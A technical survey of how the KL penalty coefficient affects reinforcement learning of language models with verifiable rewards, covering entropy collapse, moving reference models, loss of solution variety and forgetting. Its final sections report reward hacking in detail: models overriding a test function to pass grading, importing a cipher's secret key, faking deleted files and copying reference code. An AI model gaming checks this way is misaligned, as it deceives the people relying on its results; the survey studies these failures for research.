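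This experiment supports a temporary penalty, since the better run also ended with β = 0. It doesn't show that staying close to the starting model helped, because the penalty also slowed the loss of entropy, and a direct entropy term might have had the same effect. Kakkar and colleagues report that the schedule also gave the best training curve for the 31-billion-parameter model, which started with an entropy of only 0.17 and gained less from reinforcement learning.

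Zhang and Ba (2026) report in passing in *EMA Policy Gradient* that they needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's weights. They used β = 0.001 on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The paper's main proposal is about the reference model.

### Moving the reference

A fixed reference model becomes outdated as the policy improves. In He and colleagues' second stage, the policy had already overtaken the reference. Dropping the penalty solves this problem, but so does replacing the reference with a newer version of the policy, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps for R1-Zero.

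The formula for the best penalized policy shows what a replacement does. Suppose training reaches that policy, copies it into the reference and starts again. Each round multiplies the weight of a response by exp( r(y) / β ), so after n rounds the policy is

π_n(y) = π₀(y) · exp( n · r(y) / β ) / Z

where π₀ is the original reference and Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the policy that a single round would reach with a coefficient of β/n. Resetting the reference therefore weakens the penalty a little more each time, when measured from the original model.

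Resetting the reference to the current policy after each round addresses the complaint that the penalty blocks progress. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in a million attempts. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the best policy solves it about three times in a million. With resets, it solves it 31 per cent of the time after 13 rounds and 55 per cent after 14. But the same numbers apply to a cheat that the verifier rewards. Resets only delay the point at which the cheat becomes common, while a fixed reference would have kept it rare throughout training.

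Resets also remove protection against accidental losses. If the policy stops using one of two valid methods during a round, the next reference will lack that method too, and the penalty will then make it harder for the policy to recover it. Each reset also returns the measured divergence to zero, so it no longer works as a warning sign.

Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually. Their reference, which they call an anchor, is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. Every ten steps they set

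θ_anchor ← η · θ_anchor + (1 − η) · θ

where θ stands for the policy's current weights. They recommend η = 0.99. After 500 steps, the original weights still make up about 60 per cent of this anchor (0.99⁵⁰), whereas one of DeepSeek's resets removes the original model from the reference completely.

They also analyse how far the policy runs ahead of its anchor. Treat the KL divergence as a squared distance, and assume that the reward pushes the weights in one direction with a constant gradient g, and that the anchor updates at every step. The lag δ between policy and anchor then follows

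δ_next = (η − c) · δ + αg

Here α is the learning rate, and c is αβ times the curvature of the divergence in that direction. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the lag is the policy's total distance from its starting point. The policy stops when the lag reaches αg/c, where the penalty balances the reward. With η below 1, the lag still levels off, but the policy keeps moving at a fraction (1 − η) / (1 − η + c) of its unpenalized speed.

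For example, when c = 0.01, a fixed reference stops the policy at the distance it would have covered in 100 unpenalized steps. An anchor with η = 0.99 lets the policy keep moving indefinitely at half its unpenalized speed, so after 1,000 steps it has moved a little farther than it would have in 500 unpenalized steps.

In Zhang and Ba's experiments, the moving anchor gave better results than standard GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 52.8 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.3 per cent under standard GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to use a search engine averaged 34.8 on seven question-answering datasets, compared with 31.2.

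The search score rose further, to 42.3, when they changed how they computed the penalty. They calculated the divergence over the 32 most probable tokens at each position and estimated the rest from one extra sample, rather than estimating all of it from the sampled token. This was the forward KL version, and they halved its learning rate for the search task, so the estimator may not account for the whole gain. Still, with the same β of 0.001, the average score was 31.2 in one set-up and 42.3 in another, so a coefficient of that size can matter a good deal in practice. They also recommend applying the penalty token by token in the loss, whereas Shah and colleagues got better scores with k1 in the reward.

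Zhang, Liu and colleagues' RPG framework replaces the reference with the current policy, either after a set number of steps or when the average divergence per token passes a target. The second rule relaxes the penalty just as it is becoming strong enough to matter. Ziegler and colleagues' controller did the opposite, raising β when the policy went past its target distance.

Qwen3-4B was trained for 400 steps, with a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.0001 for the RPG variants. At the last step, the four RPG variants scored between 47.0 and 52.6 per cent on AIME 2025, against 44.7 for DAPO, which has no penalty. On AIME 2024, three variants beat DAPO's 54.4 per cent and the fourth scored 45.4. The methods also used different losses and clipping rules, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty or the moving reference model.

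One of their tests does isolate β. For one variant, a β of 0.0001 gave better scores and longer responses than 0.001. They also ran it with a fixed reference and report that performance "recovers", with longer responses and much lower entropy. If "recovers" means that the score matched the better of the two earlier runs, moving the reference did not raise the score at this β, though it may have kept the policy more varied. Zhang and Ba's results are therefore clearer evidence for a moving reference.

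### A penalty added after scores begin to fall

A correct verifier doesn't stop a model from overfitting to its training problems. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO. The training reward rose steadily, while accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked and then fell. The verifier applied the same test of correctness to both sets of problems. The researchers think the policy had come to rely on patterns that earned reward on familiar problems but did not carry over to new ones. Arguments for β = 0 that rest on the verifier's reliability do not cover this failure.

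In one experiment, training resumed from the checkpoint at the peak, with that checkpoint as the reference. Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then fell. With β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. When the original base model was the reference instead, performance deteriorated rapidly.

Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL, since the reverse KL hardly penalizes a policy for dropping solutions that the reference would produce. Consistent with this, they found that after 100 steps, raising β had greatly reduced the reverse KL but had much less effect on the forward KL, which is large when the policy has dropped responses that the reference still produces.

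However, the main runs used k3 in the loss, which gives the forward-KL gradient on average at each token. The failure also occurred with k2, which gives the reverse-KL gradient, so the direction of the KL can't be the whole explanation. A more likely problem is that both estimators compare the models only on text the policy writes. If the policy no longer begins a proof by induction, training with either estimator can't make it continue one as the reference would.

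To address this, they include one correct answer written by the reference model, called an anchor sample, in each group of responses. The policy then keeps learning from solutions it might have stopped producing. This alone prevented the decline in accuracy. They use only correct answers because training on the reference model's wrong answers pushed the policy away from the reference model and made training less stable.

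They also change the ratio used for clipping. In place of the policy's own probabilities, they use a mixture of policy and reference:

( α π + (1 − α) π_ref ) / ( α π_old + (1 − α) π_ref )

In this method, α is the policy's share of the mixture, not the learning rate. Suppose a token had probability 0.01 when sampled, the reference gives it 0.3, α is 0.5 and the clipping limit is 20 per cent. Ordinary clipping stops rewarding increases beyond 0.012, but the mixture allows increases up to 0.072, so the policy can quickly relearn what the reference already does well. With both changes, accuracy kept rising beyond the earlier peak. The method also replaces the reference with the latest policy from time to time, as DeepSeek does. It has no KL penalty, but it depends on a reference model even more directly than GRPO does.

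### What could explain the disagreement

| Source | Model | Task | β compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics and reasoning | Penalty in loss or reward, against 0 | Best scores at 0 |
| He and colleagues | 7B model trained on R1's outputs | Mathematics | 0.001 against 0 in the second stage | Scores stalled at 0.001 |
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | Spatial questions about video | 0.0001 against 0 | Collapse at 0 |
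| Kakkar and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | Database queries | 0.005, then 0.001, then 0, against 0 throughout | Entropy collapse and lower accuracy at 0 throughout |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.001 against 0.0001 | Better scores at 0.0001 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 0.001 to 1, against 0, from the peak | Decline at 0, delayed up to 0.1; no progress at 1 |

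These experiments differ in too many ways for any single factor to explain all the results. The quality of the reference model explains part of the pattern. The penalty did harm, or failed to help, when it pulled the policy towards a model that the policy had already surpassed, as in He and colleagues' second stage and in Huang and colleagues' trial with the base model. In the visual experiment, the reference model could still write answers in the required format, a skill the policy was losing.

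Timing may matter for the same reason. In the database experiment, the penalty applied only for the first 80 steps, while the policy was still close to its starting point and entropy was falling fastest. He and colleagues saw the harm in a later stage, after the policy had moved further away. A penalty that fades to zero fits both findings, though no group has compared a fading penalty with a constant one on the same long mathematics run. Based on Huang and colleagues' result, waiting until scores fall to add the penalty is probably too late, at least at ordinary strength.

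The freshness of the data probably matters too. In a separate set of experiments without a KL penalty or an entropy term, He and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch. With one update per batch, entropy did not collapse, even with only 16 problems per batch or 4 responses per problem. One such run lasted 2,700 steps and reached 69.2 per cent on AIME 2024. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster and generally lowered test scores. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty stabilized training on data several updates old. Hu and colleagues made only one policy update per batch, so their runs needed little additional constraint.

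But fresh data isn't enough to prevent entropy collapse, because Kakkar and colleagues also made one pass over each batch and still saw it. Their sampling may explain this. At each token, they sampled only from the most probable options that together made up 95 per cent of the probability, whereas Hu and colleagues sampled from the whole distribution. A token that is never sampled can't earn reward, so excluding rare tokens may make a policy narrow faster. The models and tasks also differed, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

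Entropy control complicates the comparison further. Both of He and colleagues' second-stage runs had an entropy term, which still encouraged variety in the policy's outputs when the KL penalty was dropped. The database runs had no such term, so the KL penalty may have been maintaining variety there. Copying β = 0 from He and colleagues' recipe without the entropy term therefore does not reproduce their experiment. They found the term's effect very sensitive to its coefficient and the training data, so they adjust the coefficient automatically.

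The large effects of tiny coefficients still need explaining. A β of 0.0001 apparently prevented a collapse, and one of 0.001 pulled a policy almost all the way back to its reference. The optimizer may be part of the explanation, because Adam and its variants divide each update by the recent size of the gradient. If, for every problem in a batch, all the responses get the same reward, the reward gradient vanishes and only the penalty's gradient is left. After enough such steps, Adam scales that gradient up to roughly full-sized updates, whether β is 0.1 or 0.0001.

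A policy that has lost the required format and gets no reward would then drift back towards the reference, where it could earn reward again. With β = 0, there would be no penalty to move it back. The same mechanism could do harm when most problems have become too easy or too hard to give a reward signal. Relatedly, He et al. found that groups with identical rewards increase the relative weight of the penalty and can make training less stable, so they leave these groups out of the batch. The Adam explanation is a conjecture, but it is easy to test by logging the two gradients separately.

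Chance could also account for some of the gaps of two or three points, though it is a much less plausible explanation for a collapse. Each comparison appears to rest on one run per setting. He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and random sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 3.2 points in such a test. The score also depends on which checkpoint is reported. One DAPO run in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiments scored 44.7 on AIME 2025 at its last step and 47.4 at its best.

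Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the comparisons measure accuracy on tasks similar to the training tasks. They therefore include any loss in mathematics accuracy caused by the penalty but omit any benefit it might have in preserving a model's ability to translate or follow instructions. This favours β = 0, yet some of the unpenalized runs still failed.

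## Effects on the variety of solutions and on earlier abilities

A model's average score can rise while it stops solving some problems altogether, or gets worse at tasks that its training did not include. Both losses matter when choosing β, because the KL penalty can be used to preserve variety and earlier abilities even when the reward has no errors.

### One attempt and many

Pass@1 is a model's average accuracy with one response per problem, while pass@k is the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries. Suppose model A solves every problem in a test 10 per cent of the time, while model B solves half of the problems 60 per cent of the time and never solves the rest. B has a higher pass@1 than A, at 30 per cent compared with 10 per cent. But with 64 tries per problem, A solves 99.9 per cent of the problems and B solves only 50 per cent.

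Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with versions that had been through RLVR. The trained models won when k was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For one of their own runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO and no KL penalty, and tested it on 821 others:

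| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

The fall in the last column amounts to about 43 test problems. Most of it came after step 150, when training accuracy was still climbing fast but test accuracy had nearly levelled off. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the gain in test accuracy and nearly all of the coverage.

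With hundreds of tries, a model can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful responses to the hardest problems that each model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level questions. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the base model's lead on GSM8K. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy improved pass@k slightly but did not close the gap, so randomness in sampling doesn't fully explain the lead either.

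Later work often found the same pattern, but not always. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on mathematics and compared their performance before and after training, at up to 1,024 tries. The most common result was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a task the base model hardly ever solved, training raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems also reversed the direction of the change in coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), which measured the best reward among 128 tries, reports a loss on CodeContests but weaker signs of one on LiveCodeBench.

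Cheng and colleagues also took 16 responses from each Qwen model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to group them by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. About 13 per cent of the trained model's responses used a method missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Those methods are not necessarily new, because a method that the base model uses 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44 per cent of the time.

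Even pass@k can miss a loss of variety, since a model that gives the same correct solution every time scores 100 per cent. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark whose verifiers check whether a response is correct and identify which solution it contains. The paper measures variety as the probability that two correct responses contain different solutions. If a model uses algebra for 75 per cent of its correct answers and enumeration for 25 per cent, that probability is 0.375, and if the split is 99 to 1, it is about 0.02.

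Training lowered this measure for Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons, across five kinds of task and three training objectives. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128. Low variety is also common in much stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but its eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average.

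### Runs that differ in the penalty

Most of this evidence concerns RLVR as a whole and gives little information about the effect of β. The models that Yue and colleagues tested included some trained with a KL term, from SimpleRL-Zoo, and some trained without one, from DAPO and from Liu and colleagues. All of them fell behind their base models at large k. Studies of the problem often set β to zero in every run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) does so for runs of about 20 passes through the data, on the grounds that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.

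In one comparison, Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to GRPO. This left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. If the penalty had preserved the starting model's mixture of solutions, pass@128 should have gone up.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and database queries. GRPO without a penalty, DAPO, and training with the usual reverse KL all lowered pass@k. Outside the training domain, the reverse-KL models did worst, answering only about 85 per cent of the problems they could solve before training.

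Stronger penalties may work better. *UpSkill* (2026), which mainly studies a reward for producing distinct kinds of response, reports that a coefficient of 0.05 to 0.10 prevented entropy collapse in an arithmetic task and supported higher accuracy over several tries. That is 50 to 100 times the coefficient of 0.001 that Yue and colleagues used. The tasks and models also differed, so the results don't show how strong a penalty must be to preserve variety, but they give no support to the idea that 0.001 is reliably enough.

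### The mixture that the penalty preserves

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective is not designed to produce varied answers. The formula for the best penalized policy implies that equally rewarded answers keep their proportions from the reference policy, even if one is 15 times as common as another. Using the forward KL, which swaps the order of the two policies, doesn't help because its best policy keeps the same proportions.

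Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy varied only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a ratio of 15 to 1 fails. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak, because an answer with a probability of one in a billion meets it but would never turn up in practice. For deciding whether to drop the penalty, the useful standard falls between these two and is whether the trained model still uses the methods that the starting model used.

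In one experiment, the KL penalty did not preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally, with β between 0.001 and 0.03. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but the formula cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because the best policy never reverses the reference's preference. The collapse must have come at least partly from the path of training, in which an early lead for one answer tends to grow. The paper's title therefore describes only part of the problem. The objective favoured the reference's mixture of answers, but the penalty was too weak to keep the policy close to it.

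Their remedy changes the reward. Among the correct responses in a batch, it picks the one that the reference finds most probable, z, and gives every correct response y the reward

r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

A response that is rarer under the reference gets a bonus that exactly offsets its lower starting probability, so the best policy gives all correct responses equal probability. If algebra and enumeration were single responses with reference probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, then at β = 0.04 enumeration would get an extra 0.04 × log 3, or about 0.044 points. In the task with two answers, many runs with this bonus learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often. The method needs a positive β because the bonus is zero when β is zero. It would also make a rare response that cheats as likely as an honest solution if the verifier accepted both.

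### Learning again from earlier answers

Li and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about the forward KL, which penalizes a policy for giving low probability to answers that the reference model generates. Before training, they sample answers from the reference and select the problems it solves almost every time. On those problems, the loss rewards the policy for keeping the stored answers probable. On harder problems, no penalty limits how far the policy can move from the reference. This method beat GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k. Because the stored answers replace the reference model, it does not have to stay in memory during training, which removes one of the practical reasons for setting β to zero.

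The result seems to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that the direction of the KL makes little difference, but Li and colleagues also changed which problems carry a penalty and, probably more important, whose text the penalty is computed on. The stored answers, like Huang and colleagues' anchor samples, include methods that the policy may have stopped using.

d'Aliberti and colleagues get a comparable benefit without any reference. When the policy first finds a new solution to a training problem, they store one example of it, and from then on they train on all the stored solutions to that problem equally. This breaks the cycle in which rare solutions become ever rarer. Replay raised both accuracy and variety at three model sizes, and its benefits persisted when they added a KL penalty. These results suggest that training on a lost solution does more to bring it back than a general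 pull towards the starting model.

### Forgetting in runs without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can also damage abilities unrelated to the training task. Two studies from 2025 are fairly reassuring about this risk when β = 0.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared GRPO, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, against supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates answers from another source. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming. With GRPO, scores on those benchmarks barely changed as performance on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores much more.

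To find out why, they used a problem small enough to train to completion many times. They trained a three-layer network to label handwritten digits as even or odd, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. They then measured how much it forgot of a second task, recognizing items of clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits alone, accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71 per cent in the language models.

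Both figures use the forward KL. The reverse KL, which the usual penalty is meant to limit, did nearly as well on the digits, with an R² of 0.93. Distances between the networks' weights did far worse, with an R² of 0.58 or less.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether distance from the original model causes forgetting or only accompanies it. For the digits, they worked out which fully correct labelling was closest to the original network, and fine-tuned on that. This supervised model forgot even less than the one they had trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to forget less because it ends up close to the original model, and they attribute this to its training data. A policy that learns from its own samples only reweights outputs it already produces, whereas outside examples can push it toward any output. In a comparison of four methods on the chemistry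 questions, the two that trained on the model's own samples stayed close to the original and forgot little, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

They support this with a theorem showing that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting policy. The theorem seems to contradict the finding that β = 0 leaves the mixture of correct answers undetermined, and Cheng and colleagues' claim that an unpenalized policy collapses onto its most common methods. The results differ because the analyses simplify training in different ways. Shenfeld and colleagues treat training as alternating between two complete steps: keeping only the correct samples, then refitting the policy to them. This leaves the ratio of algebra to enumeration at 3 to 1. Small gradient steps on a softmax instead increase algebra's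 lead.

The 3-to-1 mixture and pure algebra are almost the same distance from the reference, though, at 1.61 and 1.90 nats. A policy can therefore stay close to its starting point in reverse KL and still lose an entire method. This is how a model trained with RLVR can forget little about other subjects while its solutions on the training subject become much less varied.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the penalty reduces forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, mathematics and two safety benchmarks. Models trained using GRPO gained about as much and lost about as little with the penalty (β = 0.05) as without it (β = 0), except for the Llama models trained on instruction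 following. In the main comparison, GRPO with the penalty raised the larger Llama model's puzzle score by 60 points with no average loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 26 points with an average loss of 36.

They found a looser link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. A small Llama model that learned the puzzle through GRPO had a KL divergence of about 71 and forgot nothing. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on its own earlier answers to the knowledge questions had a divergence of only 3 and lost 14 points on other tasks. Divergences on different tasks are hard to compare because the responses differ in length and kind, but the example is a reason not to treat a low KL divergence as proof that a model has kept its abilities.

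### Long runs, old data and distant tasks

These studies suggest that dropping the penalty causes little loss of earlier abilities in a short run on fresh samples. Many reasoning runs are long and use samples that are no longer fresh. Chen and colleagues trained for two passes through the data. Learning from its own samples keeps each update close to the policy that generated them, but hundreds of updates can still move the model far from where it started, as they can with clipping. In Yue and colleagues' unpenalized run, coverage of the test problems fell faster late in training than at the start.

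Old data weakens the argument further, because the policy then learns from an earlier version's samples instead of its own. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they did not study this case. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that the data need not come from the current policy. A model that they fine-tuned on correct answers it had generated at the start of each pass forgot little or nothing, though it forgot a lot when all the answers came from the original model. But they used supervised fine-tuning, and their result doesn't address the instability that Shah and colleagues saw when reinforcement learning without a penalty used data several updates old.

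The distance to the new task also matters. Chen and colleagues simulated a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old curve nearly intact when the new task was close to it, but began to damage it as the new task moved further away. The effects of training on a narrow subject can also differ between real models. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and the models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, so a good result for one base model is weak evidence about another.

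### A penalty on correct answers only

A team from Meituan and Nanyang Technological University designed a penalty to preserve useful behaviour without holding back accuracy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) begins by splitting the forward KL into three parts. If Z is the probability that a policy answers correctly, and the superscripts + and − mark its distribution among correct and wrong answers, then

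KL( π_ref ‖ π ) = KL( Z_ref ‖ Z ) + Z_ref · KL( π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺ ) + (1 − Z_ref) · KL( π_ref⁻ ‖ π⁻ )

The first part penalizes any change in accuracy, even an improvement. The last part preserves the reference model's distribution of wrong answers. The new penalty, CoKL, keeps only the divergence between the reference model's and the trained model's distributions of correct answers, KL( π_ref⁺ ‖ π⁺ ).

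In the example of algebra and enumeration, a policy that is always right and keeps the 3-to-1 mixture has a CoKL of zero. If the mixture shifts to 99 to 1, CoKL rises to 0.60 nats. The standard reverse KL is 1.61 nats for the first policy and 1.85 for the second, so most of the standard penalty comes from the improvement in accuracy and little from the near loss of one method. The difference between the two penalties matters most when β is large. The team used β = 1, and at that value the best policy under the standard penalty would be only 40 per cent accurate in this example.

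The team first tested CoKL on an artificial task in which each problem has several correct actions, some much rarer than others. They started with a small network that closely matched this uneven distribution and trained it with exact gradients, which removed sampling noise. They compared methods at settings that gave about 96 per cent accuracy. CoKL retained more of the correct actions than training with no penalty, an entropy bonus, or a KL penalty in either direction.

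A second experiment trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on mathematics and then on general chat, with a learned reward model scoring the chat responses. The table gives normalized scores. For mathematics, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training with no KL penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after it with no KL penalty.

| Penalty during chat training | Mathematics (0.6B / 1.7B / 4B) | Chat (0.6B / 1.7B / 4B) |
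|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Reverse KL | 68 / 26 / −340 | 85 / 102 / 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 / 73 / 45 | 93 / 98 / 102 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference's correct answers | 74 / 73 / 43 | 95 / 98 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 75 / 46 | 101 / 101 / 104 |

The first row is zero by construction, which doesn't mean that the models forgot all their mathematics. The scale also exaggerates differences when the unpenalized model lost only a little, which may explain the score of −340. Even so, the largest model forgot more mathematics with the standard penalty than with none, while the two smaller ones forgot less.

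Simple fine-tuning on the reference's correct answers did almost as well as CoKL. Removing the part of CoKL that trains on those answers cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 75 to 4. Removing the other part, which stops the penalty from pushing accuracy up or down, lowered the mathematics score by only 2 points and the chat score by 3. Most of the protection therefore came from training on old answers, as in the work on variety. A team that wants this protection has to decide in advance which abilities to keep, and it needs prompts for each one and a way to tell which answers are correct. The standard penalty needs neither, but it acts only on the prompts in the current training set.

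## Experiments with verifiers that can be fooled

The case for β = 0 depends on the verifier giving the right reward for any output the policy produces. A program that compares two integers nearly meets this condition. Coding and terminal tasks need more elaborate checks, many of which have faults that a policy can exploit.

### An audit of 14,601 tasks

Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, trained models to complete jobs by typing commands into a terminal. A language model wrote the training tasks, each with instructions, starting files and a verifier, which is a program that tests the result. The team then used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check all 14,601 tasks for faults. It judged that 76.4 per cent had a verifier too weak to enforce the instructions, so a model could pass without finishing the job, and that another 10.9 per cent had the answer or the tests in the starting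 files. It found only 7.7 per cent free of faults.

These proportions come from one model's judgments about machine-written tasks, so they may not apply to benchmarks that people built carefully. A weak check also does no harm until the policy exploits it.

GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the verifier or removed the leaked answer in 12,440 tasks, and the team discarded 1,036 unrepaired tasks. They trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on the original tasks and on the repaired ones. Its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks, rose from 49.4 to 59.8 with the original tasks and to 65.6 with the repaired ones. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repair added 2.3 points, about one standard error of the difference.

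Ivison and colleagues think the repair helped because it left the model fewer shortcuts. The repair also resolved contradictions between instructions and tests, which could account for some of the gain. Even training on the unrepaired tasks raised the score by more than 10 points, so a model can learn something useful from a verifier that is faulty most of the time.

The team set β to 0 in training, and a light check of the finished model's work on Terminal-Bench 2.0 found two clear cases of cheating. In one task, the model had to break a cipher by analysing its output. It instead imported the secret key from the program, wrote that its solution "cheats by accessing feal_key directly", and submitted it anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to read, then created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the results by hand, reasoning that the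 test would probably check only the final state. Both attempts scored zero. Without a matching run that had a KL penalty, it is unclear whether β = 0 contributed to the cheating.

### How a policy learns to cheat

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark published on LessWrong in December 2025, follows a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it discovers a loophole in the grading of LeetCode programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked the model's code, and the prompt mentioned this function by name. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, and the model could pass without solving the problem. The prompt didn't mention that this was possible.

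Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09 per cent of its responses. After 200 steps of GRPO, it cheated in about 79 per cent of responses to test problems. Another 14 per cent contained both a correct solution and an attempt to replace the tests.

A cheat that appears in 0.09 per cent of responses is easy to find, since it should turn up about once every four batches of 256. If a problem is too hard to solve honestly and a passing response earns 1 point, the KL coefficient β would have to exceed about 0.14 to stop the best policy from cheating more than half the time. The benchmark does not report its β, so its result shows what GRPO can do with a loophole but does not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty.

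A verifier that can be fooled causes more trouble when the model can't solve the task honestly. *Kevin* (2025), a project to train models to write fast programs for graphics processors, found that a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation it was meant to improve on. When a model can't write a correct program, the copies may be the only responses in a group that earn any reward, and GRPO's normalization then gives them a very large advantage. The team switched to a stronger base model, which had more genuine successes to learn from. That model found a subtler shortcut, rewriting the trivial operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones untouched. The team then added a stricter check that gave no reward to any program that still used the original library's operators.

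Cheating can also take over when honest solutions are common at the start. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a faulty verifier accepted 69.5 per cent of the starting model's responses, although only 30.5 per cent were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, which used 320 sampled responses in total, it accepted 99.4 per cent, although only 2.2 per cent were correct. The results changed in the same direction with all five random seeds.

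If all accepted responses earn the same reward, the best policy under a small KL penalty keeps the original proportions of correct and incorrect responses among them. Correct responses made up 44 per cent of those accepted at the start, so that policy would have raised accuracy from 30.5 per cent to roughly 44. Accuracy instead fell to 2.2 per cent because training did not preserve those proportions. A KL penalty could in principle have prevented most of the damage, but it might have been too weak in practice, as it was in nearly all of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with two equally rewarded answers.

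Cheats win partly because the same cheat often works on many problems. Redefining a test function takes the same few lines whatever the problem is, while every honest solution is different. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines this effect by comparing a policy that shares its parameters across prompts with one that learns each prompt separately. Under plain gradient descent, the separate policy always cheated less than its base model. The shared policy's results depended on the setting, ranging from 5 per cent cheats and 93 per cent accuracy to 100 per cent cheats and zero accuracy.

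EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers had expected, and Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalize cheating from one coding problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily. A run with β = 0 may therefore show little cheating because of the model, even if its verifier is easy to exploit.

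### Changing β when cheating pays

Few experiments vary only the KL penalty in an environment with a known loophole. The closest is *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness* (2026), by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They gave models coding problems that they could solve less than 2 per cent of the time. The system prompt described three ways to cheat and asked the model not to use them. Some runs had a KL penalty in the loss (β = 0.02), and the others had none. The team used three random seeds for Olmo-3-32B and one for Qwen2.5-32B.

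The models learned to cheat with and without the penalty, as the formula predicts. Suppose the reference model cheats once in a thousand attempts. Making the cheat certain then adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, which at β = 0.02 subtracts 0.14 points from the reward, while a successful cheat earned 4 points. The penalty did change how the models reasoned about cheating.

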